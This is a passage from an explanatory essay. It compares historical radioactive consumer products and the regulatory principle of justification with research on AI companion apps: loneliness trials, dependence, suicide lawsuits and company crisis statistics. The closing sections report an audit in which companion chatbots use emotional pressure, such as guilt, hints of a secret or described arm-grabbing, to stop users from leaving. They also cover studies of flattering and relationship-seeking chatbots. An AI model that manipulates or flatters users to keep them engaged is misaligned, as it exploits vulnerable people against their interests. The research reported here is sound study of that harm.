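| Shoe-fitting fluoroscope, United States | Lost sales appeal as fear of radiation grew, with state rules speeding it up | Moderate: the machines also declined without bans, but the dates of the state bans conflict |
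| Shoe-fitting fluoroscope, Britain and Canada | Lost sales appeal | Moderate: historians found no law that could explain it |
| Lip-pointing | Publicised deaths of painters | Fairly strong: most factories stopped within about a year |
| Radium paint | Better substitutes | Strong: tritium and promethium had most of the market before the last large plant closed |

Lawsuits are not the main cause in any row, and bans are the main cause only in France. Both may still have had indirect effects that a list of dates would mostly miss. The painters' lawsuits kept their illness in the newspapers, and a shop owner who expected a ban might have scrapped a machine before the ban came.

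The comparison cannot show more precisely how much each cause contributed. Nobody seems to have counted the fluoroscopes in each state year by year, so it is unclear whether they disappeared faster where the law banned them. The three products are also famous partly because they were dangerous and are gone. A fair estimate of how often a scandal or a substitute removes a hazardous product would have to include those that stayed on sale despite both.

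## When a use of radiation is not worth any dose

The three products went off sale mainly because of fear, scandal and better substitutes, so hardly anyone in authority had to decide whether they were worth having. Radiation protection now starts with that decision, which specialists call justification. A regulator should ask whether a proposed use of radiation does more good than harm, and consider how to limit the dose only if it does. This allows the regulator to refuse a pointless use even when the risk is tiny.

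### The rule and its wording

Most national radiation rules are based on advice from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity. The ICRP's 2007 recommendations contain three principles. Justification means that any decision that changes people's exposure "should do more good than harm". Optimisation means keeping doses, and the number of people exposed, as low as reasonable given the cost. Dose limits cap the total dose any one person may receive from regulated sources, apart from medical treatment.

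ICRP intends optimisation only for uses that have already passed the first test. The American Standards Association skipped that test in 1946, when it limited the dose from shoe-fitting fluoroscopes without deciding whether shops should have them.

ICRP considers some uses of radiation unjustified "without further analysis", barring exceptional circumstances. These include adding radioactive substances to food, drinks, cosmetics, toys and jewellery. Radithor, Tho-Radia's face cream and the glowing eyes of toy animals would all have counted as unjustified, whatever their dose. ICRP leaves most decisions on justification to governments, because radiation may be only a small part of a product's total harm and the product's benefits may have nothing to do with health. It asks only that the net benefit be positive, since finding the best alternative is beyond a radiation authority's job.

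The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, has a similar rule in its basic safety standards, which many countries use for their own regulations. Under this rule, "the frivolous use of radiation or radioactive substances" in products such as toys and personal jewellery is unjustified. The IAEA's *Justification of Practices, Including Non-Medical Human Imaging* (2014) quotes the rule and defines a toy as anything clearly intended for children to play with. It defines an adornment as something a person wears in which the radioactive substance is purely decorative, such as a brooch coloured with uranium.

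A small radiation dose does not make a frivolous product acceptable. Regulators can exempt a product from licensing if it gives its user no more than about 10 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) a year, which is a little over a day's natural background radiation. But they can exempt only products they have already found justified.

American policy is less strict. The Atomic Energy Commission issued it in March 1965, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), revised it in January 2014 without changing the basis for decisions. The NRC's *Consumer Product Policy Statement* (2014) bases approval on both the exposure and the product's apparent usefulness. Staff do not normally examine usefulness closely, but it can determine whether a product is approved when the benefit is doubtful and the product would be common in homes. According to the NRC, radioactive material in "toys,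 novelties, and adornments may be of marginal benefit".

More useful products are also allowed to give larger doses. The main criterion is 10 microsieverts a year for products that glow by themselves and 50 for smoke detectors, compared with an overall public limit of 1,000. When someone asked the NRC to define words such as "useful", "frivolous" and "toy", it declined because it thought the dictionary meanings were clear enough.

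Under the 1965 policy, a clock manufacturer needed federal approval to use tritium but not the more dangerous radium, because federal atomic law did not cover radium.

### Smoke detectors and tritium watches

Putting a rough price on a small dose makes the harder cases easier to compare. Suppose that preventing a death is worth $10 million, which is close to the figures American agencies use, and count every radiation cancer as a death. Under the linear no-threshold model, with a risk of 5.5% per sievert:

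Cost of one microsievert = 0.000001 × 5.5% × $10,000,000 = $0.55

This estimate is useful only for orders of magnitude. The model may be wrong at such low doses, and the IAEA's *SSG-36 Radiation Safety for Consumer Products* warns that regulators often cannot express costs and benefits in the same units.

Smoke detectors are easily worth their radiation dose. In the 1970s an expert group of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency compared the lives they could save with the dose from a detector containing about one microcurie of americium. In the countries the group looked at, fires killed between 3 and 57 people per million in 1972. Studies suggested that a third to a half of the victims might have survived with detection systems in every building, so the group assumed 20 preventable deaths per million people a year. It estimated the householder's dose at about 1 microsievert a year.

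Benefit per person = 20 ÷ 1,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $200 a year

Cost per person = 1 × $0.55 = $0.55 a year

Optical smoke detectors contain nothing radioactive and are better at detecting smouldering fires, while the radioactive kind has traditionally responded faster to fires that burn quickly. A household that already has an optical detector gains only the extra warning from adding a radioactive one. But even if that prevented one in a hundred of the avoidable deaths, it would be worth $2 a year, still more than the 55 cents. The expert group wanted both kinds on sale, and the IAEA advises regulators not to refuse a product merely because an alternative exists.

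Whether a use is justified also depends on the choice of radioactive material. The group considered home smoke detectors containing radium as well. Manufacturers have since stopped using radium, and the IAEA reports that experts no longer consider its use in detectors justified, although a radium detector would warn of a fire just as well.

Tritium watches are harder to judge. Safety assessments have found that watches meeting the usual standards give the wearer no more than 10 microsieverts a year. To justify a dose of 10 microsieverts, the glow would have to be worth $5.50 a year to the wearer. A diver would gladly pay that much, but someone who can check the time on a phone beside the bed might not. The watch is not an adornment in the IAEA's sense, because the light lets the wearer read the time. But manufacturers also put small tubes of tritium gas in fishing floats and key rings. The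 IAEA calls the key rings novelty items, although the glow makes them easier to find in a dark bag.

### The fluoroscope against a measuring stick

A shoe shop can measure feet without radiation, using a stick or a metal plate with sliding bars. The dose from a fluoroscope must therefore be justified by the benefit it adds over these tools.

Suppose an American shoe-fitting machine gave the customer's whole body an average of 100 microsieverts per fitting, a third of the lowest dose measured at the pelvis. At today's values, the risk from each fitting would then cost $55, as much as many pairs of shoes and more than any plausible improvement in fit was worth.

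A British machine gave about a tenth of the dose, so its cost was nearer $5.50. Whether it was worth using depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-fitting pair of shoes is worth $20 more to the customer than a badly fitting one. A measuring plate provides $19 of that benefit, and the fluoroscope provides all $20.

Compared with no measurement: $20 − $5.50 = $14.50 gained

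Compared with the plate: $1 − $5.50 = $4.50 lost

The machine passes the first test but fails the second, so a regulator who chose the wrong comparison could approve it under ICRP's requirement of a positive net benefit. The second comparison is the right one because shops could already measure feet when they bought the machines. A regulator can take an existing method into account without searching for the best possible one.

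Suppose an engineer cut the American dose a thousandfold, so that the risk from each fitting was valued at about 5 cents. The machine would meet dose limits, and the only objection left would be that the picture was of little use. The IAEA's standards also rule out X-raying people for publicity, which was close to the purpose of a machine in the middle of a shop.

### A toy that kills one person in a billion

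Imagine a toy that glows all night because it contains tritium, and that causes exactly one death for every billion sold. By the same model, each owner would receive about 0.018 microsieverts, or three minutes' worth of natural background radiation. The case for refusing it runs as follows:

1. A use of radiation is acceptable only if it does more good than harm.
2. The radioactivity in the toy does some harm, namely one death per billion sold.
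3. It does no good, because children would enjoy the toy just as much without it.
4. The use is therefore unacceptable, however small the dose.

The first premise is ICRP's rule and the second is true by stipulation, so the argument depends on the third. An obvious objection is that enjoyment is a benefit. The IAEA accepts improvements in the quality of life as benefits, and adds that when a risk is trivial the benefit need not be large. The risk from this toy is very cheap:

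$10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = $0.01 per toy

The usual reply is that only the enjoyment added by the radioactivity counts, and strontium aluminate can make a toy glow without radiation. This is a good reply for most toys. But strontium aluminate's glow fades during the night, and a child who is afraid of the dark might well value a steady glow at more than one cent. Parents also accept ordinary toys with small parts, which probably choke more than one child per billion toys sold. The third premise is therefore false for some toys, and the arithmetic favours selling them.

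A general ban on radioactive toys is easier to defend than a ban on this particular toy. A real regulator would not know that the toy killed one person in a billion. Someone would have to estimate what happened when children crushed it, swallowed it or threw it on a fire, and the estimate could be wrong. The NRC also expects most unjustified proposals to come from the consumer market, where a mistaken approval is hardest to reverse. Refusing all radioactive toys avoids the work of estimating and the risk of a mistaken approval, but it also forbids a few toys that would have done more good than harm.

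Another objection is that officials should not judge taste. The IAEA partly agrees that setting social norms is not a regulator's job, and it recommends an advisory panel, which might include consumer groups and manufacturers, to keep staff from imposing their own preferences. Defenders of the rule can answer that the toy can still be sold without the radioactivity, so the rule does not judge anyone's taste.

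That answer works less well for irradiated gemstones. Neutrons or electron beams can deepen a stone's colour, and may leave it slightly radioactive for months or years. The radioactivity is an unwanted by-product of a treatment done only for colour. The IAEA treats such stones as unjustified in principle but lets each country decide otherwise. Some countries allow the treatment and others prohibit it, though shops sell the stones even in countries that prohibit it. American policy likewise permits uranium in some decorative glass, as a long-standing use. Anyone who forbids the uranium brooch but allows the gemstone is judging taste or deferring to custom.

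Whether a product is useful or a novelty can also change over time. A luminous dial was a necessity for a pilot in 1917 and is a small convenience for most people now. The IAEA therefore says regulators should review their decisions regularly, especially when new evidence appears about how safe a product is or how well it works. The NRC can also refuse a self-luminous product if it cannot foresee what people will use it for. These measures let regulators manage such changes, although a regulator that reverses a decision still has to deal with the products already in people's homes. Many products are easy to classify, such as smoke detectors, which were useful in 1977 and still are, and dolls with radium in their eyes, where the radium was never necessary.

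### Negative-ion wristbands

For well over a decade, websites have sold wristbands, pendants, pillows and yoga mats that supposedly give off healthy "negative ions" or "quantum energy". According to the NRC's *Negative Ion Products Containing Radioactive Material*, advertisers promise better circulation, slower ageing and protection from electromagnetic waves. Many of the products contain uranium or thorium, whose radiation does make ions in the air. Utah DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, warned that "negative ion technology" can be another term for radioactive material. Unlike William Bailey, who advertised the radium in Radithor, these sellers tend to mention volcanic rock or crystals.

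A wristband of this kind is not quite an adornment by the IAEA's definition, because its sellers claim that the minerals benefit the wearer's health. That claim should not help the sellers, because the IAEA's guidance requires a manufacturer to supply documentary evidence that the radioactive substance works as intended. Without such evidence, a regulator has no benefit to weigh against the dose, and the NRC says it cannot tell whether the products work.

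The dose to the whole body is low, but the skin under a pendant receives more. Tests by the Dutch public health institute suggested that wearing a pendant day and night for a year could exceed the skin dose limit of 50 millisieverts. That limit is about a sixtieth of the single dose that reddens skin.

American officials have mostly relied on advice. In May 2018, WTTW News reported, the acting director of Illinois's emergency agency said consumers "have the right to know" about the radiation and could then decide for themselves. The state and the NRC also found that some pendants contained enough radioactive material to need tighter controls, and planned to work with distributors, according to RiverBender's *IEMA Informs Consumers About Pendants Containing Trace Amounts of Radioactive Material*. The Washington State Department of Health's *Radioactive Consumer Products* reports unacceptable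 levels in some of the products the department tested.

The Netherlands went further on 16 December 2021, when its nuclear safety authority told all known Dutch sellers of ten such products to stop selling them immediately, even though it described both the radiation and the health risk as low (ANVS, *Do you have a ‘Quantum Pendant’ anti-5G pendant or a ‘negative ion’*, 2021). This comes close to refusing a product because it is not worth any dose, but it is not a pure example because constant wear could also exceed the dose limit for skin.

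The NRC's guidance of October 2024 appears to be the latest American position as of 2026. Making and selling many of these products requires a licence, but neither the NRC nor any state has granted one. The NRC's "best advice" to owners is to throw the products away, and it allows owners to put them in the household rubbish. The ANVS told Dutch owners to seal the products in a bag and keep them in a closed cupboard until someone could collect them, and not to put them in the rubbish.

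Neither approach does much to stop sales from foreign websites. The IAEA's *Consumer products* notes that no global system exists for countries to accept each other's decisions on justification, and that companies sell many such products online without the national regulator's knowledge. The ANVS had no power over traders abroad, so a Dutch customer could still order a banned pendant from one of them.

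## What is known about the benefits and harms of AI companion apps

AI companion apps may comfort people and relieve their loneliness. They may also foster dependence, take time from human relationships and, in the worst cases, contribute to a suicide. Regulators can measure the dose from a radiation product, but they have no comparable unit for the effects of a companion app. Researchers measure most of these effects by asking people how lonely, attached or well they feel.

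Studies often report their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium. If an app lowered loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, a randomly chosen user would be less lonely than a randomly chosen non-user about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the app had no effect.

### Who uses AI for company

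Replika and Character.AI are companion apps. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, but many people also use it for company. Before a trial in Britain, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 adults who matched the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. The paper gives 68% for the use of general chatbots and 5% for AI designed for companionship. If both are shares of that third, the dedicated apps had reached fewer than 2% of adults:

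33% × 5% = 1.65%

Companionship is also a small part of what people use general chatbots for. An analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, according to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. But about a quarter of people report having used AI for emotional support, according to Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*.

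Many American children use AI chatbots or companions before they turn 13, the minimum age for the most popular chatbots. In a representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used one, including more than a third of 9-year-olds (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). By age 13 the share was nearly three-quarters, according to NPR (Chatterjee, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). These figures include use for homework help.

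The best figures for companions alone are a year older. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which only 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support.

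### Relief that lasts for minutes

The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who uses the chatbot, so the groups should otherwise be alike. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trials of short-term relief. In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to a friendly chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the stranger. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who did nothing, and the change after YouTube was small enough to be chance. Loneliness fell by similar amounts after the chatbot and the stranger, but with 54 people in one group and 46 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

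A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested whether the chatbot's manner mattered. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with Jessie and by 2.1 after a chat with an assistant that used the same model but offered no emotional responses. It barely changed after a chat with a third chatbot, which could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. The difference between Jessie and the third chatbot was 0.5 standard deviations, the largest benefit in any of these companionship studies.

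The researchers also had 314 people talk to Jessie every day for a week. On average, their loneliness was 0.2 standard deviations lower after a chat than before it. But loneliness also fell from day to day among 362 people who only filled in a questionnaire, so there is little evidence that the relief accumulated over the week. The researchers claimed only that companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness", in a passage that the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes.

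A longer trial found that chatting with a chatbot gave no lasting relief from loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes 296 first-year university students who spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although students were in a less negative mood after using it. This is compatible with the result from De Freitas and colleagues, who measured loneliness just after each chat, whereas the UBC team measured it on the fifteenth day. The human pairs had also met briefly in person first, which may have given them an unfair advantage.

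Both teams built their own chatbots, whereas Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested a commercial companion app in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships after 21 days. However, a trial with about 90 people in each group would usually miss an effect as small as 0.2 standard deviations.

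The evidence is even more limited for older people, who might gain most from company at home. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials of chatbots and robots with a total of 190 participants. The average effect was a 0.67 standard deviation reduction in loneliness, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be a large reduction, a large increase or no change.

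### A month of conversation

Dependence takes longer to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

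The effects of these differences were tiny. After adjusting for time spent, people who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who chose their own topics. They were also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Loneliness fell a little overall during the trial, but every group used ChatGPT, so the fall could have come from the season or something else that changed that month. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reprints the trial's registered questions, which all compared kinds of chatbot use with each other rather than with no use.

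The trial is better known for its finding that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is no stronger than a survey's as evidence that heavy use caused these outcomes. Someone who was lonely that month for other reasons may have talked for longer.

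Kirk and colleagues came closer to isolating what makes a chatbot habit-forming. They altered a model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager for a relationship, and 2,028 adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The more eager versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. People liked these versions more at first, but this advantage shrank over the month, while people's sadness at ending conversations grew. That sadness was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the more eager versions than with the less eager ones.

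The researchers looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early signal of dependence. For every 23 people who used an eager version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern. When the eager version also discussed emotional topics, as a companion app would, it was one extra person for every 11. This is the closest thing to a dose-response estimate for AI companionship, but it is based on trends in questionnaire answers over a month. Nobody knows how many of these people would develop a serious problem.

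The eager versions had no measurable effect on emotional health. The average effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.05 either way, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small benefit or harm. People who talked about emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who talked about politics. The researchers suspect that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that could have been better spent.

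### Effects on human company

Several trials from 2026 tested how chatbots affect people's other relationships. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with a chatbot or, in a control group, using none. People with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Those with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with other people as before.

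Using AI can also increase people's preference for it. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Only people who had wanted the AI rated its support above a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally wanted a human. AI support is therefore a poor substitute for human company when people don't want it, but it may still change where they look for support next time.

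Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.1 standard deviations and met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. The break had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

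That experiment is the best evidence that chatbots displace human contact, but it provides little evidence about companion apps. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some described asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up chatbots for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable.

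### Chatbots built for treatment

The clearest lasting benefits come from chatbots with a therapeutic programme. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 977 university students to an AI support programme, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The AI programme reduced anxiety more than either alternative, and the advantage remained three months later.

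*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes another trial, in which 486 American students either used a well-being app called Flourish at least twice a week for six weeks or had only their colleges' usual support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that emotional and general well-being improved in what appears to be the same trial. Flourish calls its chatbot a companion, but conversations with it lead into short exercises from psychology. Character.AI users may instead spend that time in a romance with a fictional character, so these results cannot be generalized to all companion apps. They do show that software can help distressed people, and that a ban on all emotional conversations with chatbots would prevent some of that help.

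### Surveys and the lonely user

Trials of companion apps rarely last more than a few weeks, and few ethics committees would let researchers assign people to a year-long AI romance. Surveys can follow users for longer, but lonely people may be more likely to seek out the apps, which would make the apps look worse than they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 60 of the lonely people and 80 of the others use an app that has no effect on anyone. About 43% of users would be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users.

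Lonely among users: 60 ÷ 140 = 43%

Lonely among non-users: 140 ÷ 860 = 16%

If the app instead ended loneliness for 15 of its 60 lonely users, 32% of users would still be lonely, twice the rate among non-users, so a survey comparing the two groups would make the app look harmful even though it had helped.

There is good evidence that such selection happens. *I am here for you* (2025) found that a chatbot that talks like a friend appealed most to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Selection could explain some of that result.

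Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to show whether chatbot use comes before loneliness or after it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Both could be true, but the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness is not yet secure, because the effect appeared on only one of the two measures.

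Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no direct link with later well-being. It predicted continued heavy use, which went with slightly lower well-being, but this indirect link was 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations. People who used the app more also spent less time with others in person, but the researchers measured that time in the same survey as the final well-being scores, so they could not tell whether in-person time or well-being had changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group dropped out, and those with the best or worst experiences may have been the most likely to leave.

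Users are often enthusiastic. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's app-store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.73 stars, and the others averaged 3.96. People who dislike an app may leave without reviewing it. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that a group using Replika was less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. Unlike most users, the Replika group followed a set plan that included psychological assessments.

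The most serious benefit that users report is an end to suicidal thoughts. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published by Maples and colleagues in 2024, 30 students (about 3%) said the app had halted such thoughts. Nobody can check what those students would have done without the app, but a fair account of its effects must include their reports.

Interviews can reveal harms that a questionnaire would miss. Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their AI partners had improved their well-being. One man said his companion had helped him manage stress so well that he stopped taking his medication and gave up therapy. He considered this a benefit, but his doctor might have considered it a harm.

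### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her complaint, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, alleged that he had become romantically and sexually attached to a character from a television series, withdrawn from the people around him and told the character about his suicidal thoughts. It also alleged that the app's design was dangerous for children and that the company had failed to warn parents.

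In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other families sued, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no jury in those cases would decide whether the app had contributed to a death.

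A user's death is weaker evidence than a dial painter's bone cancer was, because suicide is much more common. Suppose that a million American teenagers use an app and that 6 in 100,000 people of their age die by suicide each year, which is roughly the recent national rate:

1,000,000 × 6 ÷ 100,000 = 60 deaths a year

About 60 users would die each year even if the app had no effect, and some of them would have used it on the day they died.

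The conversations are better evidence than the timing. A transcript can show that an app encouraged a suicidal child or failed to direct the child to help, which is dangerous whether or not it changed the outcome. Kirk and colleagues found no average harm to health from relationship-seeking chatbots, but they accept that reports of crises show a route to serious harm for vulnerable users. A grave effect on one or two people could easily go undetected in an average over 2,000 adults.

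Makers of general-purpose chatbots have faced similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT before his suicide. A rule that covered only dedicated companion apps would not have applied to ChatGPT.

### What companies can see

Chatbot companies, unlike shoe shops, can keep a full record of how each customer uses the product. OpenAI published some estimates from its records in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*. In a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The service had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

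Possible suicidal planning or intent: 800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million people

Possible psychosis or mania: 800 million × 0.07% = 560,000 people

OpenAI acknowledged that signs this rare are hard to count accurately. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1% from false positives alone, two-thirds of the figure for suicidal planning. The estimates also don't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis. The company can influence how the chatbot responds to them.

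The makers of Replika and Character.AI do not seem to have published comparable estimates, although their users are more likely to be looking for companionship. Zhang and colleagues had to recruit Character.AI users themselves and ask them about their habits. The companies could compare users who received different versions of a character, which would provide stronger evidence than a survey. But their records cover only what happens inside the app, so they can't show whether a user who stops writing has recovered, lost interest or died.

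### Which stage the evidence has reached

The four stages of knowledge used for radium and X-rays also work for companion apps, except that measuring the product means finding out how strongly an app seeks a relationship, or how often it responds dangerously to a user in crisis. Kirk and colleagues measured relationship-seeking in 100 general models released between 2023 and 2025. It rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model was more than halfway from neutral to the level that produced the most attachment in their trial. There seems to be no similar public survey of companion apps.

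| Possible harm | Hazard known | Product measured | Risk quantified | Warning agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing attachment with fading enjoyment, adults | Yes, from a large trial | General models only | Partly: one extra case per 23 people in a month | General advice |
| More loneliness or less human contact, adults | Suspected, but studies disagree | No | No | General advice |
| Giving up treatment, adults | One reported case | No | No | Yes |
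| Suicide or self-harm, minors | Probably, from individual cases | No public figures | No | Yes |

The scoping review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* similarly treats dependence and displacement of human contact as documented in some groups but not yet quantified across a whole population. It treats the evidence that companion apps relieve loneliness as emerging at best. But the benefit has been measured better than the harms, because several experiments found that loneliness fell by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations right after a chat, although nobody has shown that the relief lasts.

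Warnings about AI companions came before measurements of their harm, as they did with the fluoroscope in America. In April 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media advised that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. That November, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory against relying on chatbots in place of professional treatment. It also called for safeguards against unhealthy dependence and special protection for children.

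The evidence is weakest for children, the group those warnings most concern. The month-long trials enrolled adults, and the two-week trial of an AI friend enrolled university students, so none measured how months of using a companion app affect a 13-year-old. Researchers who suspect that an app is dangerous could not ethically assign children to use it, but they could pay teenagers who already use one to stop for a few weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with adult users of ChatGPT.

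## Do the radiation cases predict what will happen with companion apps?

The comparison between radium and companion apps is easier to test as an argument in steps:

1. Radiation products stayed on sale long after experts knew the danger when the harm was late or thinly spread, the sellers profited and the regulators were weak.
2. Companion apps share these features.
3. The features will affect companion apps as they affected radiation products.
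4. Harmful designs in companion apps will therefore persist unless something intervenes.

As it stands, the conclusion is almost impossible to refute. The radiation products disappeared because of fear, scandal, falling sales and better substitutes, and any of these could count as an intervention. A useful prediction needs a date and a measurement. For example, researchers measured in 2025 how often companion apps pressed users to stay when they said goodbye, and could repeat the count in 2030.

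### Which features went with a long delay

The first premise is true of the fluoroscope and radium paint but not of Radithor or lip-pointing.

| Product or practice | Was the harm to users or workers thinly spread? | What the seller stood to lose | The law | Years it lasted after someone measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lip-pointing | No | Little, since other methods worked | Hardly any remedy for painters | 1 |
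| Radithor | No, for heavy drinkers | About 80 cents on each $1 bottle | Covered labels, not safety | 7 |
| Fluoroscope, United States | Yes, among customers | Little for makers, perhaps more for shops | Voluntary standards, then state rules | 12 |
| Radium paint | Yes, among wearers | A useful product with many buyers | Outside federal atomic law | 34 or more |

The law was weak in all four cases, so it cannot explain why one practice lasted a year and another product lasted more than thirty. Profit doesn't explain the difference either, because Radithor was very profitable and ended sooner than the fluoroscope, whose makers earned little. Only thinly spread harm is associated with delay, but four cases are not many, and radium paint was also the most useful of the four, so usefulness may have contributed to delay too.

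The first premise is therefore safer if narrowed to the claim that products that spread their harm thinly over customers tended to stay on sale. Profit and weak laws may have been necessary for a long delay in removing a product, but they were not sufficient.

### How companion apps earn money

Companion apps sell subscriptions and extras, and many show advertisements. Companies lose this income when users leave, so they have a reason to keep users attached. They can earn money from the relationship itself, whereas a shoe shop earned nothing from a child's enjoyment of the fluoroscope unless someone bought shoes.

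In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp looked for this incentive in how apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had another AI model write the user's side of 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, ending each with a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used emotional pressure. In some, the chatbot told the user it was too soon to leave, hinted at a secret, or described grabbing the user's arm.

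The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. It was zero on Flourish, a well-being app whose maker is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. This suggests that business models matter, but the other five apps do not fit a simple pattern. Chai showed advertisements, as PolyBuzz and Talkie did, but had the lowest rate of the five.

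The audit also can't show what the companies intended. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many depictions of clingy lovers, and users write many of the characters on Character.AI. A company could therefore have left this behaviour in place without having planned it.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for people who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing." Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, not enjoyment. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

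The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, describes messages rather than time. The gain in time is small. In 20,810 conversations on Flourish, 11.5% contained a farewell. If that share also held on the other five apps, and every manipulative reply worked as well as the best one in the experiment:

Conversations with a manipulative goodbye = 11.5% × 37.4% = 4.3%

Average time gained per conversation = 4.3% × 82 seconds = 3.5 seconds

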